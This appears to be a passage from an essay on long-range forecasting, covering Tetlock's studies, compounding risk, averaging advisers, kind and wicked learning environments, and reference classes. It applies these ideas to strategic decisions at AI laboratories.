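The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. They were told to answer zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a zero could mean anything from impossible to nearly 5%. For a disaster that would kill millions, the difference between 0.1% and 4% could decide a policy, but we cannot tell from these data whether anyone could distinguish the two.

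Tetlock and colleagues also projected the scores beyond 25 years. They projected that border forecasts would, shortly after year 50, become no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear experts would still beat that standard after a century. But that is a low standard for rare events. Border forecasters had little advantage left over the benchmark in the table after 25 years.

### How risk builds up over time

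A risk that looks small each year can be large over a long period, and people often misjudge how fast it grows. Suppose an event has probability *p* each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding it for one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding it for *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 4.9% over five years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. One common mistake is to add the yearly figures, which is nearly right over five years but gives 100% over a century. Another is to average them, which leaves the risk at 1% however long the period.

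Tetlock and colleagues found that their participants' answers were closer to the formula than to simple addition. Still, most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives 10% for five years should give 41% for 25 years.

The formula also means that averaging advisers' yearly probabilities gives a different result from averaging their probabilities for a longer period. Suppose one adviser thinks a catastrophe has no chance of happening and another thinks it has a 2% chance each year. The mean of their yearly figures is 1%, which compounds to 63% over a century. Calculating each adviser's figure for the century first gives 0% and 87%, with a mean of 43%. If the laboratory thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right, it should use 43%, because it is unsure which of the two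 rates applies throughout the century.

This probably explains some of what the 1997 participants said about nuclear war. The non-experts' answers averaged 13% for the next ten years and 42% for the next hundred, although a constant 13% per decade compounds to 75% over a century. Their individual answers varied widely, which lowers the average for the century even if everyone applies the formula correctly. The nuclear experts' averages of 5% and 40% fit the formula almost exactly.

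For AI, the assumption of a constant yearly risk is doubtful. If a risk of 1% a year lasted only ten years, until someone found a reliable safeguard, the total risk would stay at 9.6% however much further ahead the forecast reached. If the yearly risk grew as systems became more capable, the total could be much higher than the formula gives. A long-range forecast of AI risk is therefore partly a forecast of how the yearly risk will change.

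### What older predictions can teach

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to learn from long-range predictions published over past decades, which would avoid waiting 25 years for a new study. He concluded that little could be learned from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

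Even predictions that can be scored usually come without probabilities, so nobody can check the forecaster's calibration. Studies also rarely compare them with a simple method, such as extending a trend, to show how hard the predictions were. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since often nobody planned to check. Where one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why.

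Muehlhauser's last reason concerns the relevance of Tetlock's questions, which were precise, had clear sets of possible answers, and were mostly about things whose past rate of change could inform a forecast. Open Philanthropy's own forecasts about its grants are often imprecise, written quickly, and sometimes about things that have never happened. The same is true of many forecasts that matter for AI strategy.

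Muehlhauser did not conclude that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in 2015 that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser checked the original scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase suggests. An unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project offered similar evidence. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as chance would predict. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods, though the report cannot show this.

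Newer tournaments avoid many of these problems but need time to produce results. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions, and superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on them.

### The dispute over futurists

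Karnofsky takes a more favourable view of the old predictions in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky considered predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, which were detailed and not obvious, but not by Heinlein's, some of which were that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

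A few months later, Luu reached a much harsher conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the best of them was right 10% of the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who claimed 86% accuracy, scored 7%. Kurzweil had assumed that almost every kind of progress would keep accelerating, and had predicted in 2001 that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

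Luu and Karnofsky looked at different people and also disagree about scoring. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in a separate category, which Karnofsky left out when calculating success rates. Luu counts near misses as misses and objects that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which could hardly turn out false. Even so, Luu accepts that stricter scoring would leave the three writers well ahead of the futurists.

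One of their disagreements is about how to aggregate ratings. Volunteers had rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. Of all the ratings pooled together, 12% were "true". But when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true. Luu's method seems better, because volunteers could skip predictions and the pooled figure therefore depended on which ones they happened to rate.

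Luu's scoring is more careful, but a success rate means little without some measure of difficulty. Getting 10 of 100 predictions right is twice the expected number if well-informed people would have given each a 5% chance, while getting 90 right is fewer than expected if they would have given each a 95% chance. Luu addresses this in Kurzweil's case by noting that his correct predictions were mostly cautious, such as that no economic collapse would stop growth. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and that others could reasonably judge the same record differently.

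Neither side's evidence bears much on averaging, because few of these predictions included probabilities and nobody combined them. Luu finds that the worst predictors applied one big idea to everything, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs, while the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply. But Luu picked the accurate predictors from memory, already knowing they had done well.

### Why long questions can look easier than short ones

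Forecasting websites record probabilities and clear outcomes for thousands of questions, though few of these questions ran for long. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analyzed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their predictions. Surprisingly, the forecasts appeared to become more accurate as they reached further ahead. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year ahead, 0.149 at three to five years and 0.140 beyond five years.

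The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose half of a site's one-year questions come true but only 10% of its ten-year questions do. Someone who knows only these rates will score 0.25 on the short questions and 0.09 on the long ones, despite being unable to tell which events will happen in either group.

Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. niplav's analysis of PredictionBook and Metaculus found that forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than later ones, even though longer-running questions received more accurate forecasts overall. The Good Judgment Project's scores showed the same pattern. Comparing across questions can completely hide the loss of accuracy in earlier forecasts. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Grilo (2023) found almost no correlation (0.01) between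 how long a question ran and its Brier score across 1,374 Metaculus questions.

The long-range questions that have resolved on a young website are also unrepresentative. A question about whether an event will happen by 2050 can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until 2050. Metaculus opened in 2015, and when Grilo collected the data in March 2023, only eight resolved questions had forecasts made five years before the answer. These sites therefore provide some evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a few years ahead, but almost none about forecasts decades ahead.

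### Whether averaging helps less at long range

The scores show that people forecast the same event less accurately when they do so further in advance. Averaging could improve forecasts as much at long horizons as at short ones. To test this, Tetlock and colleagues drew random groups of different sizes from their participants and scored each group's mean forecast. The mean of a large enough group beat both the average individual and the benchmark at every horizon and on both topics. The improvement was largest at 25 years.

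This fits the error identity, because more disagreement means a larger gain from averaging, and people tend to disagree more about the distant future. A more complex method, which tried to combine what different people knew by looking at how far each had moved from the base rate, did best at 5 and 10 years. At 25 years the simple mean was slightly better, even though the researchers had given the complex method the actual rates of change. They suggest that people have separate pieces of useful knowledge about the next decade, but that their disagreements about the next 25 years are mostly noise.

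So the benefit of averaging did not shrink in the one study that measured it this far ahead. But even when averaging removes more error from long-range forecasts than from short-range ones, the error that remains can still be much larger. The example below uses invented figures for ten forecasters and the earlier formula for correlated errors.

| | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Average member's squared error | 0.050 | 0.150 |
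| Correlation between errors | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.023 | 0.110 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Share of error removed | 54% | 27% |

Averaging reduces error more at long range than at short range, but the error that remains is almost five times as large because the forecasters have more of their error in common.

Forecasts may share more error at longer horizons. Dillon points out that wars, economic growth and other large developments can upset many long-range forecasts at once, as the pandemic did for forecasts made in 2015. On PredictionBook, events happened less often than people expected, a bias that grew with the horizon and that averaging would not remove. Dillon fitted a rough correction that turned a 50% forecast into about 45% for events less than a year away and about 32% for events more than five years away.

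Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, examined economic forecasts from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research and concluded that systematic optimism may explain why the institute's growth forecasts are weak at long horizons. Dixon suggests correcting for this optimism, which is possible because the institute has a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

Without such a record, a laboratory can't be sure whether to raise or lower its advisers' long-range forecasts. In Tetlock's data, the 25-year forecasts were about 6 percentage points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on borders. Lowering all of these forecasts because of the PredictionBook results would have made the border forecasts worse.

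Averaging forecasts can therefore remain good advice at ranges where the forecasts are no longer accurate enough to be useful. The mean of ten advisers' forecasts of the state of AI in 2040 may be better than a typical adviser's forecast but still too inaccurate to base a decision on.

### Years and the pace of change

All these studies measure the horizon in years, but how much changes in a year varies widely by topic. Even on two slow-moving topics, errors grew 2.5 times as fast on one as on the other. AI changes much faster than borders do, so a three-year forecast about AI may effectively be a long-range forecast.

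Suppose a forecaster predicts some measure of AI performance five years from now and underestimates its doubling time. If the forecaster assumes two years and the true doubling time is 20% longer, the forecast will be too high by a factor of 1.3. If the forecaster assumes six months and makes the same 20% mistake, the forecast will be too high by a factor of 3.2. The second error is larger because the forecast covers ten expected doublings instead of two and a half.

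The Metaculus data also suggest that a forecast's subject can matter more than how many years ahead it reaches. In March 2023, according to Grilo, the crowd's forecasts had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 across all topics and 0.237 on AI. Giving every AI question the same probability, equal to the share that had come true, would have scored 0.232. All these questions had resolved within eight years of the site's opening, so no forecast reached further ahead than that. Another Metaculus formula, which gives more weight to people with better records, scored 0.168 on AI questions, so some forecasters had useful knowledge that was lost in the plain crowd forecast. However, only about 50 AI questions had resolved, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

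In some fields, forecasts can be useful even 25 years ahead. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models gave reasonably well-calibrated forecasts of economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. In one of the models, a variable simply moves up or down at random from its latest value. Such a model can be well calibrated by giving a wide range of outcomes, provided future changes are about as large as past ones. That condition is in doubt for AI, because people disagree about the speed of progress.

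Some factors in AI strategy change slowly, such as how long it takes to build a power station or pass a law. A laboratory considering a two-year delay may be able to forecast the electricity supply at the end of that period quite well and still have little idea what its competitors' models will be able to do.

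## When experience teaches good judgment

People usually get good at a type of judgment by making it many times and finding out how they did. Tournament forecasters can do this within months. Someone who advises AI laboratories on strategy may never find out which advice was right, so they may have to rely on skills learned elsewhere.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is quick, complete and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is late, missing or misleading. In *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, Didau (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist who makes a forecast and soon sees what the weather does. The contrasting example is an emergency room physician, who often doesn't learn what happened to patients after they left.

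Another of Hogarth's examples, taken from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is a physician in early 20th-century New York who was famous for recognizing typhoid in its early stages. He thought the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before diagnosing them. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. Thomas called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary". He got quick and plentiful feedback, but each new case made him more confident in a method that was making people ill.

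In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more precise by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. In their example, a manager hires people using a test and judges from past hires how well it predicts performance. The table shows four ways this judgment can go wrong, with invented parallels from an AI laboratory.

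| Mismatch | Manager | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Never hires people with low scores, so never sees how they would have performed | Never releases models it judges too risky, so never sees whether they would have done harm |
| Changed reference class | Doesn't know that the strongest graduates have stopped applying | Expects rivals to behave as they used to, although the cautious ones have left the market |
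| Treatment that changes the result | Gives new hires excellent mentors, so they do well even if the test is poor | Adds safeguards to models it judges risky, so few cause accidents and the warnings look mistaken |
| Nothing in common | Judges candidates by their looks | Judges strategic advice by how famous the adviser is |

Collecting more cases reduces random error but may not help with these mismatches. If a laboratory adds safeguards to every model it judges risky, a thousand releases without an accident won't show whether its judgments were right.

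Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough random noise, people may predict less well in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. A changing environment can also be kind if the change follows a regular pattern that people can learn, such as the seasons. They could likewise learn a trend in AI performance for as long as it stayed steady.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting someone's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had spent his studying skilled professionals such as firefighters, so they had expected to disagree.

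Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, from cues they couldn't at first describe. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a stock's performance, the price would already reflect it.

Kahneman and Klein also think that most experts are skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good with firm data such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher may have learned from hundreds of experiments which training methods work, but never had a chance to learn how governments respond to warnings. The researcher may feel equally sure about both. People's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, so weak and repetitive evidence can make them very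 confident.

They classed long-term political forecasting as a task with almost no usable cues, because Tetlock's experts had done no better than newspaper readers. That conclusion now looks too strong, given how well Tetlock's nuclear experts forecast 25 years ahead. The two conditions apply only to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A strategist who meets neither condition shouldn't trust intuition, but might still make a useful forecast by working from base rates.

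### What an AI strategist can learn from

In each year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They could also see their scores and rankings (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The answer to a typical question was clear within months, and the forecasters had no real influence over it.

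An AI strategist faces far fewer comparable decisions. Suppose one adviser gets 70% of yes-or-no decisions right and another guesses. After five decisions, there is a 36% chance that the guesser's record is at least as good as the skilled adviser's. After 100 decisions, the chance is about 0.2%. Few laboratories will make even five decisions that are similar to one another and as important as whether to delay training a new model.

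The results also arrive late. If a laboratory delays a model in 2026 to prevent accidents in the 2030s, its advisers will have given much more advice before anyone can judge whether the delay helped. By then, AI may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

Even then, nobody will know what would have happened without the delay. A similar problem led Tetlock to start studying experts, as he recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the mid-1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been failing anyway. Both sides kept their general views, because nobody could observe the 1980s without Reagan.

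A strategist's forecast can also change the outcome. If a laboratory predicts that a rival will rush, it may speed up its own work, which gives the rival a reason to rush. The prediction then comes true for much the same reason as the typhoid diagnoses did. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of an accident persuades a laboratory to add safeguards and no accident follows, the forecaster looks wrong even though the warning was useful.

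Strategists could learn from one another's decisions, but they tend to hear the same few stories, such as the history of the atomic bomb. Ten people who have studied the same case have still learned from only one case. The familiar cases may also be unrepresentative. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of journalists who study only successful businesses to find out what makes a business succeed. People who study only today's leading AI laboratories could make the same mistake.

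### Which judgments about AI get an answer

These problems affect some judgments about AI much more than others.

| Judgment | When an answer comes | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What the next model will score on an existing benchmark | Weeks or months | Very little |
| What a company's revenue will be next quarter | Months | Very little |
| Whether a legislature will pass a bill | Months, or a year or two | Very little |
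| Whether a safety method works on current models | Months | Whether it will work on later models |
| Whether a new law made companies more careful | Years | What they would have done without it |
| Whether a research agenda lowered the risk of catastrophe | Perhaps never | How large the risk was with and without it |
| Whether joining a laboratory helped | Perhaps never | Who would have taken the job instead, and what they would have done |

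Forecasters can build a record on the judgments near the top, but that record may be weak evidence of their skill at those near the bottom. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, suggests that many technology questions are about whether an announced event, such as a model release, will happen as planned. A strategist also needs to know what the release will lead to.

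One response is to use events that can be checked soon as early signs of slower developments. Tetlock describes asking experts to choose such signs and estimate how informative each would be. For a scenario of widespread warfare by autonomous robots by 2025, one possible sign was a Boston Dynamics robot completing an Army navigation course by 2020. The experts considered this 2.5 times as likely if the world was heading toward such warfare as if it was not. On that estimate, someone who gave the scenario a 10% chance should raise it to about 22% if the robot succeeded.

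Anyone could check whether the robot completed the course. The figure of 2.5 is much harder to check, because doing so would require many long-range scenarios with known outcomes. Tetlock doesn't claim that the experts' figures were right. People using this method therefore learn whether the signs appeared but not whether they interpreted them correctly, which is what matters for strategy.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

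There is a good case that forecasting skill is general. On this view, accurate forecasters succeed because of habits that work on almost any topic, such as starting from base rates, revising in small steps and being open to having been wrong. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years across hundreds of questions. The subjects ranged from the Syrian civil war to Spanish bond yields, and nobody could have been an expert on all of them.

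People can also learn some of these habits quickly. Chang and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's brief training improved Brier scores by 6–12% in each of the four years. In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used in each forecast. Using comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) was most clearly associated with accuracy. The training's advice on politics, such as knowing who holds power and what they want, was not associated with better forecasts. These results support the idea of a general skill. However, people may have used comparison classes mainly when good ones were available, and good ones are less common for decisions about AI.

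A year of feedback in the tournament did not by itself clearly improve people's forecasts. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had taken part before scored the same as untrained newcomers (0.39 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better). In the third year, the returning forecasters did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). People who updated their forecasts more often tended to do better. The feedback may have been more useful for finding the best forecasters than for improving the rest.

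*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the most direct study of that question, tested superforecasters, ordinary tournament forecasters and undergraduates on problems unlike tournament questions. In one problem, 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, and a scan gives a positive result for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Participants had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 8%. Of the superforecasters, 40% got this right, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters did best or tied for best on every kind of task in the study.

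However, the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability, so part of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from how the project had treated them. When superforecasters got the probability problems wrong, their errors were about as large as other people's. Most importantly, the problems supplied all the necessary figures, whereas an AI strategist has to decide which figures are relevant and often has to guess them.

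Sceptics reply that researchers have found forecasting skill only where feedback could be used to identify the people who had it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are, by definition, the small group whose past forecasts were accurate, and that tournament questions must be narrow and easy to check. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, adds that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In research by Tetlock and other members of the Good Judgment Project, the best forecasters also knew more about geopolitics, an advantage they would not automatically have on a technical subject.

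There is little evidence from outside geopolitics. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that accurate forecasts in geopolitics and finance had similar features, such as more references to past events. That suggests the same habits work in both fields, but it doesn't show that someone who forecasts well in one will forecast well in the other.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a closer test, in which superforecasters and specialist academics predicted the effects of development programs several years ahead. It reports no significant difference between the two groups' best guesses, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect. So generalists matched specialists in a field new to them, on questions about what an action would achieve. Researchers could measure those effects, though, and the paper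 acknowledges that forecasting catastrophes over a century is a very different task.

AI forecasters make it easier to test one method in many fields. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, letting models search for news and web pages improved their accuracy in 60 of 72 combinations of model and field, but every model became less accurate in at least one field. A method that generally helps can therefore do harm in a particular field, and the researchers could identify those fields only because the questions had resolved.

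On balance, this evidence supports the idea of a general skill that carries over across topics, at least when the questions have clear answers. A laboratory has reason to prefer advisers who start from base rates and change their minds readily, but much less reason to expect them to outperform others by as much as superforecasters did in tournaments.

Tetlock is cautious about this too. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback is so slow. One remedy they propose is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Forecasters could also practise in a simulated world. IARPA has run a project in which teams make predictions about the strategy game Civilization 5, where researchers can check what would have happened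 if events had gone differently. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect people who do well in the game to reason better about the real world. In Hogarth's terms, the game is a "kind" environment for learning to predict the game, but its lessons apply elsewhere only if the two settings match.

### Averaging when nobody can identify the best judge

A wicked environment seems to strengthen the case for averaging, since a laboratory that can't tell which adviser is best has little reason to follow just one. But it also leaves the advisers' shared errors uncorrected, and averaging doesn't remove them. This example uses invented figures to compare the two effects. One of five advisers has an error variance of 0.01 and the other four have 0.04 each, with independent errors. The last column adds an error with variance 0.02 that all five share.

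| Method | Expected squared error, no shared error | With shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an adviser at random | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Follow the best adviser | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Take the plain mean | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Take the mean with the best possible weights | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a track record, the laboratory can't use the second or fourth method. It loses little accuracy here, because the plain mean is nearly as good as the best-weighted one and better than the best adviser alone. Most of the remaining error is the part the advisers share, which good feedback might have revealed.

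The plain mean would be less accurate than the best adviser if most of the advisers were poor. If the weaker four each had an error variance of 0.09, the mean's expected squared error would be 0.035 with the shared error included, compared with 0.030 for the best adviser. Metaculus could leave weak bots out of its team because it had their scores, but in a wicked environment poor advisers can keep their reputations for a long time.

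A laboratory can assess advisers without knowing how their forecasts turned out. One way is to check whether their probabilities are consistent with one another. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which giving more weight to people with more consistent probabilities made the combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple mean. Another way is to rate their written reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that a language model's ratings of forecasters' explanations worked better than human ratings in one forecasting tournament. Both methods could help a laboratory decide how much weight to give each adviser, but researchers tested them on questions with known answers. The methods may not detect an adviser who reasons carefully and consistently from a mistaken view of how AI companies behave.

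Averaging also reduces inconsistency, which is a problem in any environment. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher, Goldberg, built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Goldberg didn't use the correct diagnoses to build the models, which did better because they applied each clinician's usual reasoning more consistently. Averaging several advisers' forecasts removes some of the same random variation, even if the advisers never learn who was right.

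In a wicked environment, averaging is therefore better than picking an adviser at random or by reputation, but the average is less trustworthy than it would be elsewhere. A laboratory considering a delay could also consult someone who has seen how companies behave when regulators delay a new drug, since that person is less likely to share its staff's mistakes.

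## Probabilities and reference classes for events without precedent

An AI laboratory considering a delay can estimate the probability that a rival will take the lead by looking at a set of past cases, called a reference class. It could look at how companies behaved when regulators delayed a new drug, or at pauses in an arms race, or at late product launches. Each choice assumes that the laboratory's delay resembles those cases, and each might suggest a different probability. When an event has no close precedent, some people conclude that it has no probability at all. Others accept that it has one but doubt that anyone can estimate it well, which is the more serious objection for AI strategy.

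### Whether a unique event has a probability

The mathematician Richard von Mises, writing between the world wars, defined the probability of an outcome as the frequency with which it occurs in an endless series of similar trials. An insurer can talk about the probability that a 40-year-old man will die within a year because there are many such men. Von Mises held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one particular man. Under his definition, we can't assign a probability to the failure of the laboratory's delay.

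In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't because the situation is too unusual to group with others. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that nobody could calculate a probability for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he concluded. Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote that line in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as an example of the scepticism they set out to test.

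Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, developed a subjective view of probability, in which a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, as shown by the bets they would accept. Someone who gives an accident a 30% chance considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the accident happens. The accident doesn't have to be repeatable, because the person can bet on it once.

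Betting also shows why these beliefs should follow the rules of probability. Suppose the same person puts the chance of no accident at 80%, and so pays 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no accident. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them will pay out, so the person loses 10 cents whether or not there is an accident. The person would avoid this loss if the two probabilities summed to 1.

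The subjective view gives a one-off event a probability that can guide a decision. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a model is in effect placing a bet, even if it never writes down the odds. But the view's requirement that probabilities be consistent is weak. An adviser who gives an accident a 1% chance and its absence 99% is as consistent as one who says 60% and 40%, and betting theory alone can't show which adviser is closer to the truth.

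The blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Scott Alexander, 2024) argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. In both cases, 50% describes the balance between heads and tails, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask.

A 50% chance of heads justifies the same bet on a coin's next toss whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is unknown. The amount of evidence behind the 50% matters when a decision-maker can wait and learn more. After five heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, it is now 86% if every bias was equally likely at the start. A laboratory with little evidence behind a 50% estimate should therefore expect new information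 to change it more than if the estimate were well supported. Some philosophers express this difference by using a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Alexander also suggests that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But that figure depends on how the person lists the possibilities. An even split between "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" gives 50%, while an even split among "AI destroys it", "something else destroys it" and "nothing does" gives AI 33%. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, because people know some relevant facts, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. He adds that AI is probably more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies won't give the right answer either.

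### The reference class problem

Suppose the laboratory wants to know the chance that its next model will cause a serious accident. In this invented record, 2 of 400 past models caused one, which gives an estimate of 0.5%. Both were among the 20 models that were more capable than any before them, and using only that class gives 10%. Only three past models could carry out research unaided, and none of them caused an accident, which gives 0%. The next model belongs to all three classes. Models in a narrower class are more similar to the new one but provide less data, and no past model was exactly like it.

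In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the main interpretations of probability all have their own versions of the reference class problem, which people usually regard as a problem for the frequency view.

| Interpretation | What a probability is | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of similar cases in which the event happens | Which cases count as similar |
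| Classical | The share of equally possible outcomes that include the event | How to divide up the outcomes |
| Logical | How strongly the evidence supports the event | Which evidence to include and how to describe it |
| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce the event | Which features define the set-up |
| Subjective | A person's degree of belief | Which facts the belief should fit |

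The subjective view might avoid choosing a reference class by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek argues that such a permissive view doesn't explain why anyone should use probabilities to guide their actions. If it also requires beliefs to fit observed frequencies, it has to specify the class in which to count them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, since people still need to know which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

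Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of an accident is 0.5% given only that the laboratory is releasing a model, and 10% given that the model is the most capable yet. These figures no longer conflict, because they are conditional on different information. But Hájek concedes that anyone who has to act must still decide which one to use.

### What tournaments show about unique events

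Mellers and colleagues, who study forecasting tournaments, answer the sceptics by citing the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever left. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tournament forecasters' probabilities for such events were still useful.

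Friedman and colleagues tested how much detail those probabilities contained. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project. To imitate the vaguer language of intelligence reports, they rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band, then scored it again. If the forecasters could only tell likely events from unlikely ones, rounding would have made their scores only slightly worse. The table shows how much rounding worsened the median Brier score.

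| Bands | Untrained, working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (official US intelligence scale) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Three (low, moderate or high confidence) | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two (likely or unlikely) | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their original scores were low. Their median score was 0.032, and a 141.7% increase raises it only to 0.077, still less than half the untrained forecasters' median of 0.162. Seven bands kept nearly all the information for a typical question, but the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11.

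The results are weaker for probabilities near zero, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. Friedman and colleagues also divided the scale into seven equal bands, so that any forecast below about 14% became 7%. Rounding these low forecasts made the median score 0.5% better for forecasters as a whole. But it made superforecasters' median score 32.2% worse, so they could apparently distinguish chances such as 1% and 7%. We can't tell from rounding to such wide bands whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

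Numbers also communicate a forecast more clearly than words, which helps even with a single decision. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The invasion failed. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of the word "possible" spanned up to 43 percentage points. A laboratory is better off hearing "30%" than "a fair chance", even if nobody can check whether 30% was right.

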